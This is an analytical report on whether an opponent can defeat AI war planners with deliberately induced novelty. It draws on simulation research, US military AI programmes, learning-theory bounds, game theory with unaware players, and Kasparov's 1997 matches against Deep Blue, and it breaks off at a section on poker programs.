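# Can deliberate novelty defeat AI war planners?

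## What is the idea, and what do AI war planners do today?

An AI war planner is a system that proposes or chooses military courses of action. It may advise a staff of officers, or people may follow its output without question. A course of action is a complete candidate plan that specifies which forces do what, where and when. The planner works from experience, which may be records of past wars and exercises, simulated battles, or written text. A rival who knows this might try to beat it with a weapon, a tactic or a political move that none of that material contains. This report uses "induced novelty" to mean a real situation that an opponent creates because it lies outside the planner's experience. People hoped to win this way before computers existed, and the usual example is the German defeat of France in 1940.

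Scenario Zero, a small simulated battle in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023), shows the idea in its simplest form. An AI agent controls a fighter jet for the blue side, which must destroy a red ammunition store and evade two nearby surface-to-air missile launchers. As long as the missiles have the range the agent is used to, the jet gets through and destroys the store. When their range increases, the missiles shoot down the jet on a course that used to be safe. The agent does not detect the change or replan. It sends more aircraft on the same mission, and the launchers destroy those too.

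Chadwick and colleagues, most of whom work for US Navy research centres, offer this as an illustration and give no loss rates, so it is best read as an example of how planners can fail, not as evidence of how often they do. The set-up also favours the surprise because the agent has complete control of the jet, whereas an officer who had lost two aircraft on one route would probably have asked why before sending a third.

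### What a planner learns from

The most obvious source of training data is the record of past operations. A learning system can use past situations, what commanders did in them and how each turned out to fit a model that predicts outcomes or imitates good choices. But as Chadwick and colleagues point out, military historical data are usually too scarce or too unreliable to train an accurate model, and this pushes developers towards simulators.

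A planner can generate its own experience in a simulator, usually through self-play. It begins with more or less random moves, fights a very large number of simulated battles against copies of itself, and adjusts after each one so that the choices that led to wins become more likely. The copies improve too, so the opposition keeps getting harder without any human examples. A tactic meant to surprise the planner may therefore be one it has already faced thousands of times, even if the tactic appears in no history book. But the planner cannot have faced anything the simulator's programmers left out, such as a missile that flies 60 km when every missile in the program has a range of 50 km.

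Many recent projects build the planner around a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, and connect it to other software. In *IFPV* (2026), a research prototype, a language model drafts candidate plans that respect limits of space, resources and coordination between units. A simulator then plays out each plan, modelling movement, weapon ranges, random hits and misses, suppression and damage, while another model makes enemy countermoves in real time. The plans' scores go back to the drafting stage.

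A planner of this type draws on experience from the text that trained its language model, the documents the staff supplies for the current operation, and the simulator's tables of weapons and rules, so it is harder to say what is new to the system as a whole. A missile with a longer range than any before it would be absent from the training text, but an officer who knew about it could correct one number in a spreadsheet. Surprising such a planner therefore depends less on what its model learned than on what its side's intelligence service has found out.

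### How a situation can differ from the training

The range of situations from which a system learned, with their frequencies, is its training distribution. Distribution shift is a difference between those situations and the ones the system now faces. Some notation helps here. Let *x* stand for everything the planner receives about a situation and a possible course of action, and *y* for how that course of action turns out. The training distribution gives every pair a probability, which splits into two factors:

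P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is given that input. Either factor can change without the other.

If only P(x) changes, the planner's inputs are unfamiliar, but they relate to outcomes in the same way as before. This happens when a planner trained on desert campaigns has to plan in mountains, provided that its inputs describe the features of mountains that matter. The planner may still do badly, because it had little chance to learn how those features affect outcomes. But the inputs differ noticeably from its training data, so a fairly simple check can flag them before anyone acts.

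A change in P(y | x) is harder to catch because the inputs look the same as before but now lead to different outcomes. Scenario Zero is an example if the agent receives only positions. Aircraft on a route that passes 55 km from a launcher are out of reach of missiles with a 50 km range, but missiles with a 60 km range can hit them. The sensor picture is identical in both cases, so the difference becomes apparent only after an aircraft is lost, unless intelligence about the missile comes from another source.

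Which of the two changes has occurred therefore depends on how engineers built the planner as well as on what the enemy did. If the agent also receives the missile's range as an input, the same weapon produces a value that never appeared in training, a 60 where every example had a 50. Even then, the agent may not use the number well, because a neural network cannot learn the effect of an input that never varied in training. A route planner that draws a circle of the stated radius around each launcher would handle the new range correctly.

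Weather and terrain also produce distribution shift, but an opponent can choose which shift to cause. Suppose a planner copes with 99 out of every 100 unusual situations. If these situations arise at random, it fails once in a hundred. An opponent who knows which situation defeats the planner, and has the means to create it, can make it fail every time. An average score over many unusual test cases is therefore a poor guide to how a planner will perform against an opponent. However, the opponent has to find the weak spot first, by probing, by espionage or by building a similar planner to experiment on, and it can exploit only situations it can bring about.

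### What counts as new

Whether something is novel depends on what the agent has already modelled or trained on. Chadwick and colleagues give the example of a missile that flies 51 km, which is strictly a novelty to an agent whose model of the world has a maximum of 50 km. It would not be one to an agent whose training included some variation in range. They propose drawing the ranges of test missiles from normal distributions, with means of 50, 55 and 60 km for easy, medium and hard novelty. The easy distribution has a standard deviation of 2 km. If a planner had trained on ranges drawn from it, about 31% of its training missiles would have flown 51 km or more, and about one in 160 would have reached 55 km. Only about one in 3.5 million would have reached 60 km, so even a million simulated battles with one missile each would probably not include a single case.

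A novelty can also be rare without being harmful. The literature calls the 51 km missile a nuisance novelty, a difference that a detector may flag but that most likely doesn't change the right decision. A jet that stays 70 km from every launcher is safe whether the missiles reach 50 km or 60. The danger depends on the safety margin, and a planner that optimises hard can leave very little. The shortest way around a circular danger zone runs along its edge, so an agent trained to save as much fuel as possible may pass at 50.5 km, where one extra kilometre of missile range is enough to kill it. Some novelty even helps the planner's side, as when the enemy tries a new weapon that works worse than the old one.

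Chadwick and colleagues worked under SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. SAIL-ON researchers sort novelty into eight levels according to which part of the world has changed. The examples below are the paper's suggestions for Scenario Zero.

| Level | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things with no will of their own | A town or embassy nearby that the jet must not hit |
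| Agents | The kinds or abilities of actors | Missiles with a longer range |
| Actions | The ways in which other actors can behave | Launchers that can move |
| Relations | Static relationships between entities | A launcher closer to a no-fire site |
| Interactions | Behaviour that affects several entities over time | A mobile launcher that closes in on the jet |
| Rules | Constraints on everyone | A delay between every order to fire and the shot |
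| Goals | What other actors want | Launchers whose task is to kill the jet, not to guard the store |
| Events | Changes that no actor brought about | An enemy jet that appears halfway through |

A new weapon, such as the longer-range missile, belongs among the agents. A new tactic, such as moving launchers between shots when they used to stay put, belongs among the actions. Political aims fall under goals, though the table's example is modest. Launchers that guard a store have reason to fire as soon as a jet approaches it, but the same launchers, if their purpose were to hunt the jet, might hold fire until it could no longer escape. A government would be making the same kind of change on a larger scale if it stopped trying to hold territory and fought only to make the war unpopular in the enemy's capital.

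The hierarchy sorts novelties by type, and Chadwick and colleagues warn that a higher level is not necessarily harder to detect or handle. The enemy jet in the last row is a poor example of an event, because events are by definition changes that no actor willed. A rival therefore cannot induce an event, so the other seven levels are the relevant ones for a contest between opponents.

Induced novelty differs from deception, which needs false information such as a dummy launcher, because the long-range missile is real. It also differs from data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the material a planner learns from, because everything the planner learned about the old missile may have been true.

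### The Nellis sprint

The most cited evidence on the quality of the AI planners that armed forces have now comes from a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, the third in a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, six industry teams and one from the Nellis Air Force Base unit that hosted the experiment took part, alongside American, Canadian and British operators. The task was to produce courses of action for problems such as a long-range strike or moving aircraft to another base. The machines took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were judged viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

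The comparison is uneven because the 97% is for the best of several tools, while the 48% is for the people in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiment, added further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company with the winning tool had put all the data into a uniform format beforehand, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative documents. The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. None of the six industry tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force team's model.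 One of the operators told Henley that some of the machine's output was "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on.

This result is evidence against the assumption that an unfamiliar situation hurts AI planners more than human staff. The scenario was new to both, and both received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and weapon data. The people often forgot or misremembered it under stress, while the best AI tools retained all of it. Breaking Defense concluded that people do best in familiar conditions and that AI can absorb a lot of new information without trouble.

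At Nellis, however, the organisers wrote down the new facts and handed them over before the problem began. A rival who has built a longer-range missile will not disclose its specifications. The standard of success was also limited. Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, explain "viable and tactically valid" as, in essence, whether a plan could work within constraints such as fuel and the available forces. A plan can meet that standard and still lose to an enemy who does something the briefing left out. The simulation also could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. The sprint is good evidence that machines handle new facts quickly once somebody has supplied them, but it provides little evidence about how they handle a novelty that an opponent has hidden.

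The series has continued. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week sprint, reported in September 2026, in which a Space Force member led a crew that included Air Force battle managers, partly to find out whether the two services face the same command problems.

### Planners at headquarters

Thunderforge is the American project closest to war planning in the full sense. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners and the commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as first users. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025) gives the requirements from the Unit's documents. The software should summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans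 and orders, and wargame courses of action automatically, comparing their advantages and risks. Intended uses include developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre.

Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge in the second half of its 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. An official of the command told Defense One that it was already using a language model to assess courses of action (*INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, 2025). According to the same report, the idea is for the model to analyse past behaviour, and an opponent with a new move would hope to exploit that reliance on the past. Scale AI's brochure *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* now advertises a 36% cut in planning time, but this is the seller's own figure and doesn't measure the quality of the plans.

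Agent Network is newer and closer to the fighting. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, launched it in June 2026 with its commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Its software agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the department's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The release describes it mainly as a tool for battle management and targeting, while MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also lists operational planning among its purposes. Agent Network builds on the technology behind Maven Smart System, which the United States has used at scale in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, testified in *Written Statement for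 the Record* that Maven has over 50,000 users and that it and a companion data platform enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets. These figures show how heavily American forces rely on such software to find and process targets, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it can design a campaign.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes AI that follows military doctrine through the entire planning cycle as largely unexplored in existing research. The public record also covers the United States better than its rivals, which publish far less. Defense One cites a study that found Chinese companies building AI for decision support and combat simulation, some of them with contracts from the Chinese military.

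### How far people still decide

Officially, people make the decisions. The Department of War states that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself. Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025) describes Thunderforge's workflows as "always under human oversight", and according to the Air Force's account of the Nellis sprint, the final decisions stay with humans. No public source describes a headquarters that carries out a machine's campaign plan without anyone reading it first.

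Human approval only partly protects against novelty. A commander who picks from a list chooses among options the planner could generate, and if the planner's model doesn't include the enemy's next move, every option may ignore it. The commander then has to think of that move unaided and overrule a system that has usually been right. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that the danger lies in automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's recommendation. They say it replaces judgement with deference, and that commanders who defer get less of the practice that forms judgement. Their argument is based on military theory, and how strong the effect would be in a real headquarters is still an open question.

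Faster planning and smaller staffs could both weaken the human check. A person who receives options within seconds, and is under pressure to answer as fast, has little time to wonder what is missing. Richards and Arrington favour smaller, more expert headquarters in which AI does much of the work of producing information, but they also warn that cutting too much human expertise would make a headquarters less resilient. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Scale AI already describes moving people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". In common usage, a person "in the loop" approves each decision, while a person "on the loop" supervises and steps in when something looks wrong. Such a supervisor can guard only against surprises that look wrong early enough to act on.

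### Five conditions for a win

Scenario Zero makes the surprise look easy because it assumes that the agent knows only one missile range, nobody on the blue side corrects the agent, and the red side gets its better missile at no cost. In a real conflict, induced novelty wins only if all of the following conditions hold.

1. **The planner depends on experience.** Its choices must rest on what it has learned, in a way that fresh intelligence, a general model of physics or an alert officer does not make good. A planner that computes its routes from the current weapon data depends on experience much less than the agent in Scenario Zero does.
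2. **The rival can create something truly outside that experience.** A move that surprises newspaper readers may be routine in a simulator, and a weapon that exists only as a design creates no situation at all.
3. **The planner then decides badly, not just differently.** An unfamiliar situation may lead it to a cautious plan that works well enough. The scoring for Scenario Zero allows for this: a lost jet earns 0, a destroyed store with no losses earns 1, and an agent that detects the change and aborts the mission without loss earns 0.5.
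4. **The rival does better there.** The comparison is with what the rival could have achieved by ordinary means. Confusion on the planner's side is worth nothing if the rival's own forces are just as lost, or if the new weapon took the money for a hundred old ones that would have done more damage.
5. **The gain comes before the planner or its staff adapts.** Every aircraft lost in Scenario Zero was evidence about the new range. Researchers are trying to build agents that use such evidence, and people can use it already, so the rival needs a gain that is large or irreversible by the time the other side catches on.

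If a rival were 70% sure of each condition, and the conditions were independent, the chance that all five held would be about one in six. They are not independent, and some of the links help the rival, because a planner that relies heavily on past data is also more likely to decide badly when those data stop applying. The second and fourth conditions conflict. The less a situation resembles anything that has happened before, the more likely it is to be outside the planner's experience, but the less practice the rival's own troops and commanders will have had in it.

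## When can a new move beat a trained planner, in theory?

A situation can be new to a planner without making it decide badly. Learning theory, the mathematics of generalising from examples, puts a limit on how much damage newness can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the limit for systems that answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a course of action will succeed. If a system's error is the share of cases it gets wrong, then

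error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½*d* + λ

The term *d* is a distance between the two settings. Any two rules that the planner could have learned will disagree on some share of cases in the old setting and some share in the new one. Half of *d* is the largest difference between those two shares for any pair of rules. If two rules disagree on 10% of old cases but on 40% of new ones, and no other pair has a larger difference, ½*d* is 0.30. Training gave the planner little reason to prefer one of these rules to the other, because they agreed on most of the cases it saw, but the choice matters a great deal in the new setting. The last term, λ, is the sum of the old-setting and new-setting errors of the single rule that does best across both.

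Suppose a planner is wrong on 5% of old cases, ½*d* is 0.30, and the best joint rule is wrong on 1% of cases in each setting, so λ is 0.02. The planner's error in the new setting is then at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37. This follows from how often the planner and the best joint rule can disagree. In the old setting they disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 6% of cases. In the new setting their rate of disagreement can be at most 30 percentage points higher, or 36%. The best joint rule is wrong on 1% of the new cases, so the planner is wrong on at most 37%.

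The 37% figure is an upper limit on the planner's error, not a forecast. The two rules that drift apart may both be quite unlike the one the planner learned, in which case its error could stay at 5% or even fall. A new move therefore makes failure possible but doesn't guarantee it. The limit is still high enough to matter, especially for a plan that rests on many judgements. If a plan needs ten independent judgements to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% at an error of 5%, and about 1% at 37%.

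The distance *d* depends only on the distribution of the planner's inputs, P(x). A change in P(y | x), where familiar inputs lead to different outcomes, affects λ instead. In Scenario Zero, suppose the agent receives only positions, and 30% of the routes it considers pass between 50 and 60 km from a launcher. The longer-range missile doesn't change the positions, so *d* is zero. But every route in that band was safe before and is dangerous now. Any rule based on positions must therefore be wrong about each of these routes in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. If the agent's old error was 5%, its new error must lie between 25% and 35%, so the ceiling is close to the actual error in this case.

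In any case, a staff could not calculate the ceiling before a surprise. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate *d* from inputs alone, although *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that such distances can be hard to estimate because they require a search for the worst case. The joint error is a bigger problem. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), measuring it usually takes at least some cases from the new setting with known outcomes, and in war those cases are fights against the new weapon.

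Once such cases arrive, the planner can retrain on a mixture, with a weight α on new cases and 1 − α on old ones. Ben-David and colleagues prove that the error on this mixture differs from the error in the new setting by at most (1 − α) × (½*d* + λ). With the figures from the first example, this bound is 0.32 if the planner ignores the new cases and 0.16 if it gives them half the weight. But the first few fights are a small sample, and a planner that weights them heavily will also learn patterns that occurred by chance.

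### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

All of this treats the new setting as given, whereas a rival picks it to do harm. Game theory deals with that directly. Let *u*(p, q) be the planner's average score when it plays strategy p and its rival plays q, and suppose that whatever one side gains the other loses. The minimax theorem, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, states that there is a value *v* and a strategy p* for the planner such that

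*u*(p*, q) ≥ *v* for every q

and that the rival has a strategy which holds the planner to *v*. So p* is an equilibrium strategy, and no other strategy guarantees more. As Brumley (2003), in *HYPANT*, summarises the conditions, the game must have two players and a finite number of moves, one player's losses must equal the other's gain, and both must know all the moves and preferences. Hidden cards or troop positions are no obstacle as long as both sides know what could be hidden.

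The planner's guarantee holds "for every q", which covers every strategy the rules allow, including those nobody has ever tried. A new move within the rules, one that the planner's model allows but its training rarely or never showed, is part of some q, so it cannot push the planner's average below *v*.

Suppose, for example, that a planner plays rock-paper-scissors by choosing among the three moves at random, with equal probability. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against rock, the planner is equally likely to tie, win or lose, so its average score is zero. The same is true against paper and scissors, and therefore against any mixture or sequence of the three. A rival who played rock 50 times in a row would gain nothing on average, even if that sequence never appeared in training.

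A planner that predicts its enemy from past behaviour has no such protection. Suppose the records show a rival who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter each. The best reply is to play paper every time, which earns an average of 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 points per round as long as the rival keeps to its habits. If the rival switches to scissors, the planner loses a point every round to a move already in the records. The planner is vulnerable because it assumes the enemy will go on as before. The equilibrium player gives up the quarter-point to avoid relying on that assumption.

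The guarantee also holds only on average, so the planner can still lose any particular round, and a war may have few rounds. For the weaker side, *v* may still be a defeat, just the least bad one possible.

### A fourth move

Now the rival adds a move called "well". Rock and scissors fall into the well and lose to it, while paper covers it and wins. The planner's model contains only the original three moves. The table gives the planner's score for each combination of moves. The planner can use the bottom row only if it learns to play the well too.

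| Planner's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Against well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Well | +1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A planner that still plays rock, paper and scissors equally often averages −1/3 per round against a rival who always plays the well, because the well beats rock and scissors and loses only to paper. The minimax theorem still holds, but "for every q" covers only the strategies in the game the planner solved, which did not include the well. In this report, a change of the rules means an action, capability or aim, like the well, that the planner's model of the conflict does not contain.

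Suppose the planner then adds the well to its model and solves the game again. Playing the well is now never worse than playing rock and sometimes better, so rock drops out, and the new equilibrium is paper, scissors and well, one third each. That averages zero against paper, scissors and well, and wins a third of a point against anyone who still plays rock. The rival's expected gain from its surprise is therefore

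1/3 × the number of rounds before the planner adapts

or 10 points if that takes 30 rounds and 1 point if it takes three. A rival who goes on playing nothing but the well after that is asking for trouble, because a planner that notices can answer with paper every time.

This assumes that the planner's side can copy the new move. If the well is a weapon that it cannot build, it has only rock, paper and scissors against a rival with all four moves. Its best mixture is 3/9 rock, 4/9 paper and 2/9 scissors, which loses 1/9 of a point per round against best play. Adapting removes two thirds of the original loss, but the remaining third continues for as long as only the rival has the weapon. The planner would suffer that remaining loss even if it had known about the well for years, so surprise does not cause it. Accounts of a successful new weapon can easily miss this distinction and credit novelty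 for an advantage that came from better equipment.

### How real planners fall short of the guarantee

No AI war planner plays an exact equilibrium of a real war, most obviously because it can only compute an approximation. The shortfall is called exploitability, which is *v* minus the strategy's average score against the best possible opponent. If the planner plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, a rival who always plays paper wins 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points per round, so the planner's exploitability is 0.1. No new move within the rules, however strange, could average more than that. But nobody can examine every reply in a model of a whole campaign. Even two-player no-limit poker, a far tidier contest, has about 10 to the power of 161 decision points, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

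Engineers cope with games of that size by leaving some actions out of the model, and each omission gives a rival a small chance to exploit the planner. In an auction, the model might include a bid of $100 but not $101. A human would see nothing new in the $101 bid, but it is outside the game the planner solved. A crude remedy is to treat the unknown action as the nearest known one. A better remedy is to solve the rest of the game again with the real action included, which cut exploitability by about 90% in one of Brown and Sandholm's poker experiments.

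The simulator can also score outcomes wrongly. If its score for every combination of strategies is within δ of the truth, a strategy that is optimal in the simulator falls at most 2δ short of the real *v*, because the real *v* can be at most δ above the simulated one and the strategy's real result at most δ below it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.02 therefore leads to a shortfall of at most 0.04. The longer-range missile turns a perfect mission worth 1 into a lost jet worth 0, an error so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

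A planner that knows every move can still lose if it has the wrong scores. Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018), in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe a rock-paper-scissors variant in which any win or loss that involves scissors counts double. The equilibrium becomes 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors. A planner that still plays each move a third of the time loses an average of a third of a point per round to a rival who always plays rock, the same amount it would have lost to the well.

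If a planner computes a guaranteed minimum for its own score, that guarantee holds whatever the enemy wants. A wrong estimate of the enemy's aims does harm when the planner uses it to discard moves that the enemy would supposedly never make. For example, a government that fights only to make the war unpopular in its opponent's capital may accept battlefield losses that a model of territorial war rules out as irrational. The planner's own score may also be wrong, for instance if it counts ground held when the government it serves will fall over casualties.

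In war, one side's gain is not always the other's loss either, since both can lose from escalation and both can gain from a truce. This makes equilibrium strategies much less reassuring. In a standard example, which *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) uses for another purpose, two people want to attend a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Going to Bach together is an equilibrium, and so is going to Stravinsky together. If each follows the equilibrium they prefer, they go to different concerts and both score zero. This cannot happen in a two-player game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because any combination of the two sides' equilibrium strategies is itself an equilibrium. A planner in a real crisis could still choose the strategy with the best result it can guarantee itself, but that result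 may be far worse than what restraint on both sides would have achieved.

### Players who do not know every move

The economist G. L. S. Shackle complained in 1972 that game theory leaves out surprise, "the most powerful and incise element in the whole art of war". The standard theory assumes that both players know every move. Theorists have since developed games with unawareness, in which players may not know some of the moves. Halpern and Rêgo's *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) gives military technology that an enemy does not know about as one of its motivating cases.

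Halpern and Rêgo replace the single game with several. One describes the conflict as it really is, and the others describe it as some player may believe it to be at some point. Each player has a strategy for every game that it might take to be the true one. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each of these strategies is a best reply within the game its player believes in, and Halpern and Rêgo prove that such an equilibrium always exists. The contest with the well is a simple case. The planner believes in a game with three moves and plays them equally often. The rival knows all four moves, knows what the planner believes, and plays the well. Each side is playing a best reply in the game it believes in, but the planner loses an average of a third of a point per round. So the equilibrium describes how an unaware player will behave, but doesn't guarantee that the player will do well.

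Being unaware of a move is different from giving it zero probability, as Heifetz and colleagues show with an example about an adviser. A decision maker knows of only one state of the world, in which policy A is right. An honest expert, who shares her interests and would be heavily penalized for lying, recommends policy B. If she had considered a second state and given it zero probability, she could turn to it now, because only that state explains the advice, and she would switch to B. If the second state has never occurred to her, she concludes that the expert has behaved irrationally and sticks to A. She may also invent a false third state that would explain the advice, and draw the wrong lesson from it.

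This fits Scenario Zero well. A planner with a variable for missile range, even one fixed at 50 km, can attribute the loss of a jet at 55 km to a wrong range value. Without that variable, it may attribute the loss to bad luck, a mechanical fault or a launcher in an unexpected place, each of which suggests a different, useless remedy. The clock in the rock-paper-scissors example therefore runs until the planner finds the right explanation, which can be well after the effect first appears. The well is obvious as soon as the rival plays it, but a new jamming technique may be mistaken for a broken radio for weeks.

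Unawareness can also be partial, as when a side suspects that its enemy has something but can't say what. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", a placeholder in the player's model whose consequences the player estimates as well as it can. They compare this to a chess program that stops searching at some depth and assigns the position a rough value. They add that a side which suspects an unknown weapon may put off a decision or make peace overtures. The idea is attractive for an AI planner because a plan that collapses if anything unlisted happens will score worse than one that keeps a reserve. But the planner has to guess how serious the unknown threat is. If it guesses too low, it will be unprepared for the surprise, and if it guesses too high, a rival can keep it from acting by bluffing about a weapon that doesn't exist.

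Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, considers what happens after the surprise. In his simplest example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two things the agent might do, and delegating is better for her in both cases. But the agent takes a third option she didn't know about and scores 10, while she scores nothing. Next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls such games "self-destroying" because rational play reveals a move that the unaware player didn't know about. He distinguishes learning, in which a player discards possibilities, from discovery, in which a player adds one. A planner that can only adjust the probabilities of moves it already knows can learn in this sense but can't discover, so its loss of a third of a point has no obvious end.

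Schipper also proves that in any finite game, some process of rational play and discovery leads to a point where nobody finds anything new. This only partly protects a planner from surprise. Even at that point, players may disagree about what the game is, because one side may not know about a move that the other doesn't use. Schipper's players also care only about the current round, so none would save a surprise for a better moment, and their game does not grow as they play, whereas real rivals keep inventing new moves.

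### What the theory predicts

Changing the rules should work better against a well-trained planner than making an odd move within them. A new move within the rules can win no more than the planner's exploitability, which good training reduces. But more training of the same kind doesn't help against an action that the planner's model leaves out. For example, a planner trained only on rock-paper-scissors could still lose to an opponent who adds a fourth move, the well, which beats both rock and scissors. Changing the rules has much less of an advantage against a planner that merely imitates or predicts past behaviour, since an ordinary move at an unexpected moment may be enough to beat it.

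The theory also predicts that faster re-planning reduces the loss from surprise. If each round matters equally, a planner that finds the right explanation and a new strategy in a tenth of the time suffers a tenth of the loss. But rounds in war rarely matter equally. If the first one destroys an air force or takes a capital, adapting by the second does little good. The model also assumes that the rival's new move has no development cost and needs no practice.

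If a strange but legal move defeated a strong machine, the minimax theorem would still hold. The defeat would mean that the machine's exploitability had been high all along, no matter how many ordinary games it had won.

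## Have unusual moves beaten game-playing machines?

People have tried for decades to beat strong chess, poker and Go machines with unfamiliar play. An exact equilibrium strategy would be safe on average against any legal move in these games, but the strongest machines only approximate one. That leaves weaknesses an opponent can exploit, but only after finding them.

### Kasparov's openings against Deep Blue

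A chess program's opening book is a list of early positions with recommended moves for each. As long as the game stays in the book, the program replies at once without calculating. An opponent can play an odd but harmless move to take the program out of its book sooner, hoping it will play worse on its own.

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, tried unusual moves against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, in 1997 and lost the match 3½–2½. He had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before.

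| Game | Kasparov's colour | His opening | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Réti, a quiet opening | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Black | A passive line of the Ruy Lopez | Deep Blue won |
| 3 | White | 1.d3, a rare first move | Draw |
| 4 | Black | Caro–Kann, turning into a Pirc | Draw |
| 5 | White | Réti again | Draw |
| 6 | Black | Caro–Kann with an early pawn move to h6 | Deep Blue won |

The oddest first move came in game 3, when Kasparov played 1.d3, moving the queen's pawn one square. Most players would move a centre pawn two. He expected Deep Blue to handle the opening worse without its book, but within a few moves the game had turned into a form of the English Opening, a standard system that players usually reach by a different order of moves. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that Kasparov quickly built up a dominating position, then sacrificed a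 pawn and never had serious winning chances again. He didn't win the game, though his first move did him no obvious harm.

In game 2, Kasparov chose a line that was unusual for him but that other grandmasters had played. According to Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich's *A new era*, he chose it immediately before the game, thinking that Deep Blue would not find it in its database of openings. But Deep Blue took its first nine moves from its book and the next eight from a larger database of grandmaster games. The game left that database only at move 19, by which time Deep Blue had a comfortable position.

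In game 4 Kasparov chose an opening he had never played in a tournament. Nunn, a grandmaster who annotated the game, describes this as a continuation of the anti-computer strategy. Kasparov got a cramped position but later outplayed the machine. He missed at least one win, and the game ended in a draw.

Game 6 lasted only 19 moves. On his seventh turn Kasparov moved a pawn to h6, which allows White to sacrifice a knight for a very strong attack, and Deep Blue made the sacrifice. Accounts differ on why he played the move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew about the sacrifice but assumed that his pawn move was missing from Deep Blue's opening book, and he expected a quieter reply. Schaeffer and Plaat think he played two familiar moves in the wrong order. If the wiki is right, he risked the deciding game on a guess about the machine that he could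 not check.

Deep Blue did not depend on its book enough for the tactic to work. The book held only a few thousand positions. Deep Blue also had the larger database, drawn from 700,000 grandmaster games, which gave each known move a bonus or a penalty based on how often strong players had chosen it and how well it had done. When the database ran out, Deep Blue could still examine about 200 million positions a second. Game 2 of the 1996 match shows how little the book mattered. A configuration error left Deep Blue without it throughout the game, yet the database kept the machine on known lines until move 13, and it came out of the opening with a respectable position. It lost the game, but only after 73 moves.

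Kasparov had spent his career learning which plans suit which positions, and by playing odd openings he also gave up that advantage in several games. "While I was playing anti-computer chess I was also playing anti-Kasparov chess," he wrote afterwards. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that both his losses came in openings favoured by his rival Anatoly Karpov, which Kasparov had studied mainly from the other side of the board.

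Six games are a small sample, and the openings were not the only reason for the result. Kasparov resigned game 2 in a position that analysts soon judged to be a draw, and he missed wins in games 4 and 5. Schaeffer and Plaat believe he played the better chess overall. If he had finished those games well, people might now cite 1.d3 as a clever way to beat a computer.

Kasparov's 1996 victory over Deep Blue is better evidence of what worked. After losing the first game of that match, he studied how the program played, found weaknesses and won three of the remaining five games. A program of that kind searches only to a limited depth, so its calculations don't include the later benefits of a slow plan. In the last game, Kasparov patiently improved his position until Deep Blue's pieces were stuck in a corner. Those moves were not new to chess. IBM then hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, who spent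 months testing the machine and improving its chess knowledge. By Kasparov's account, the slow strategy worked perfectly in the first game of the 1997 match but never again in that match.

### Bets that poker programs left out

Deep Blue's model of chess contained every legal move, but designers of poker programs in the 2010s had to leave most legal bets out of their models.

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, match the other's bet, or raise by any amount up to all their chips. Before each hand, one player must put in a fixed sum called the big blind. Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

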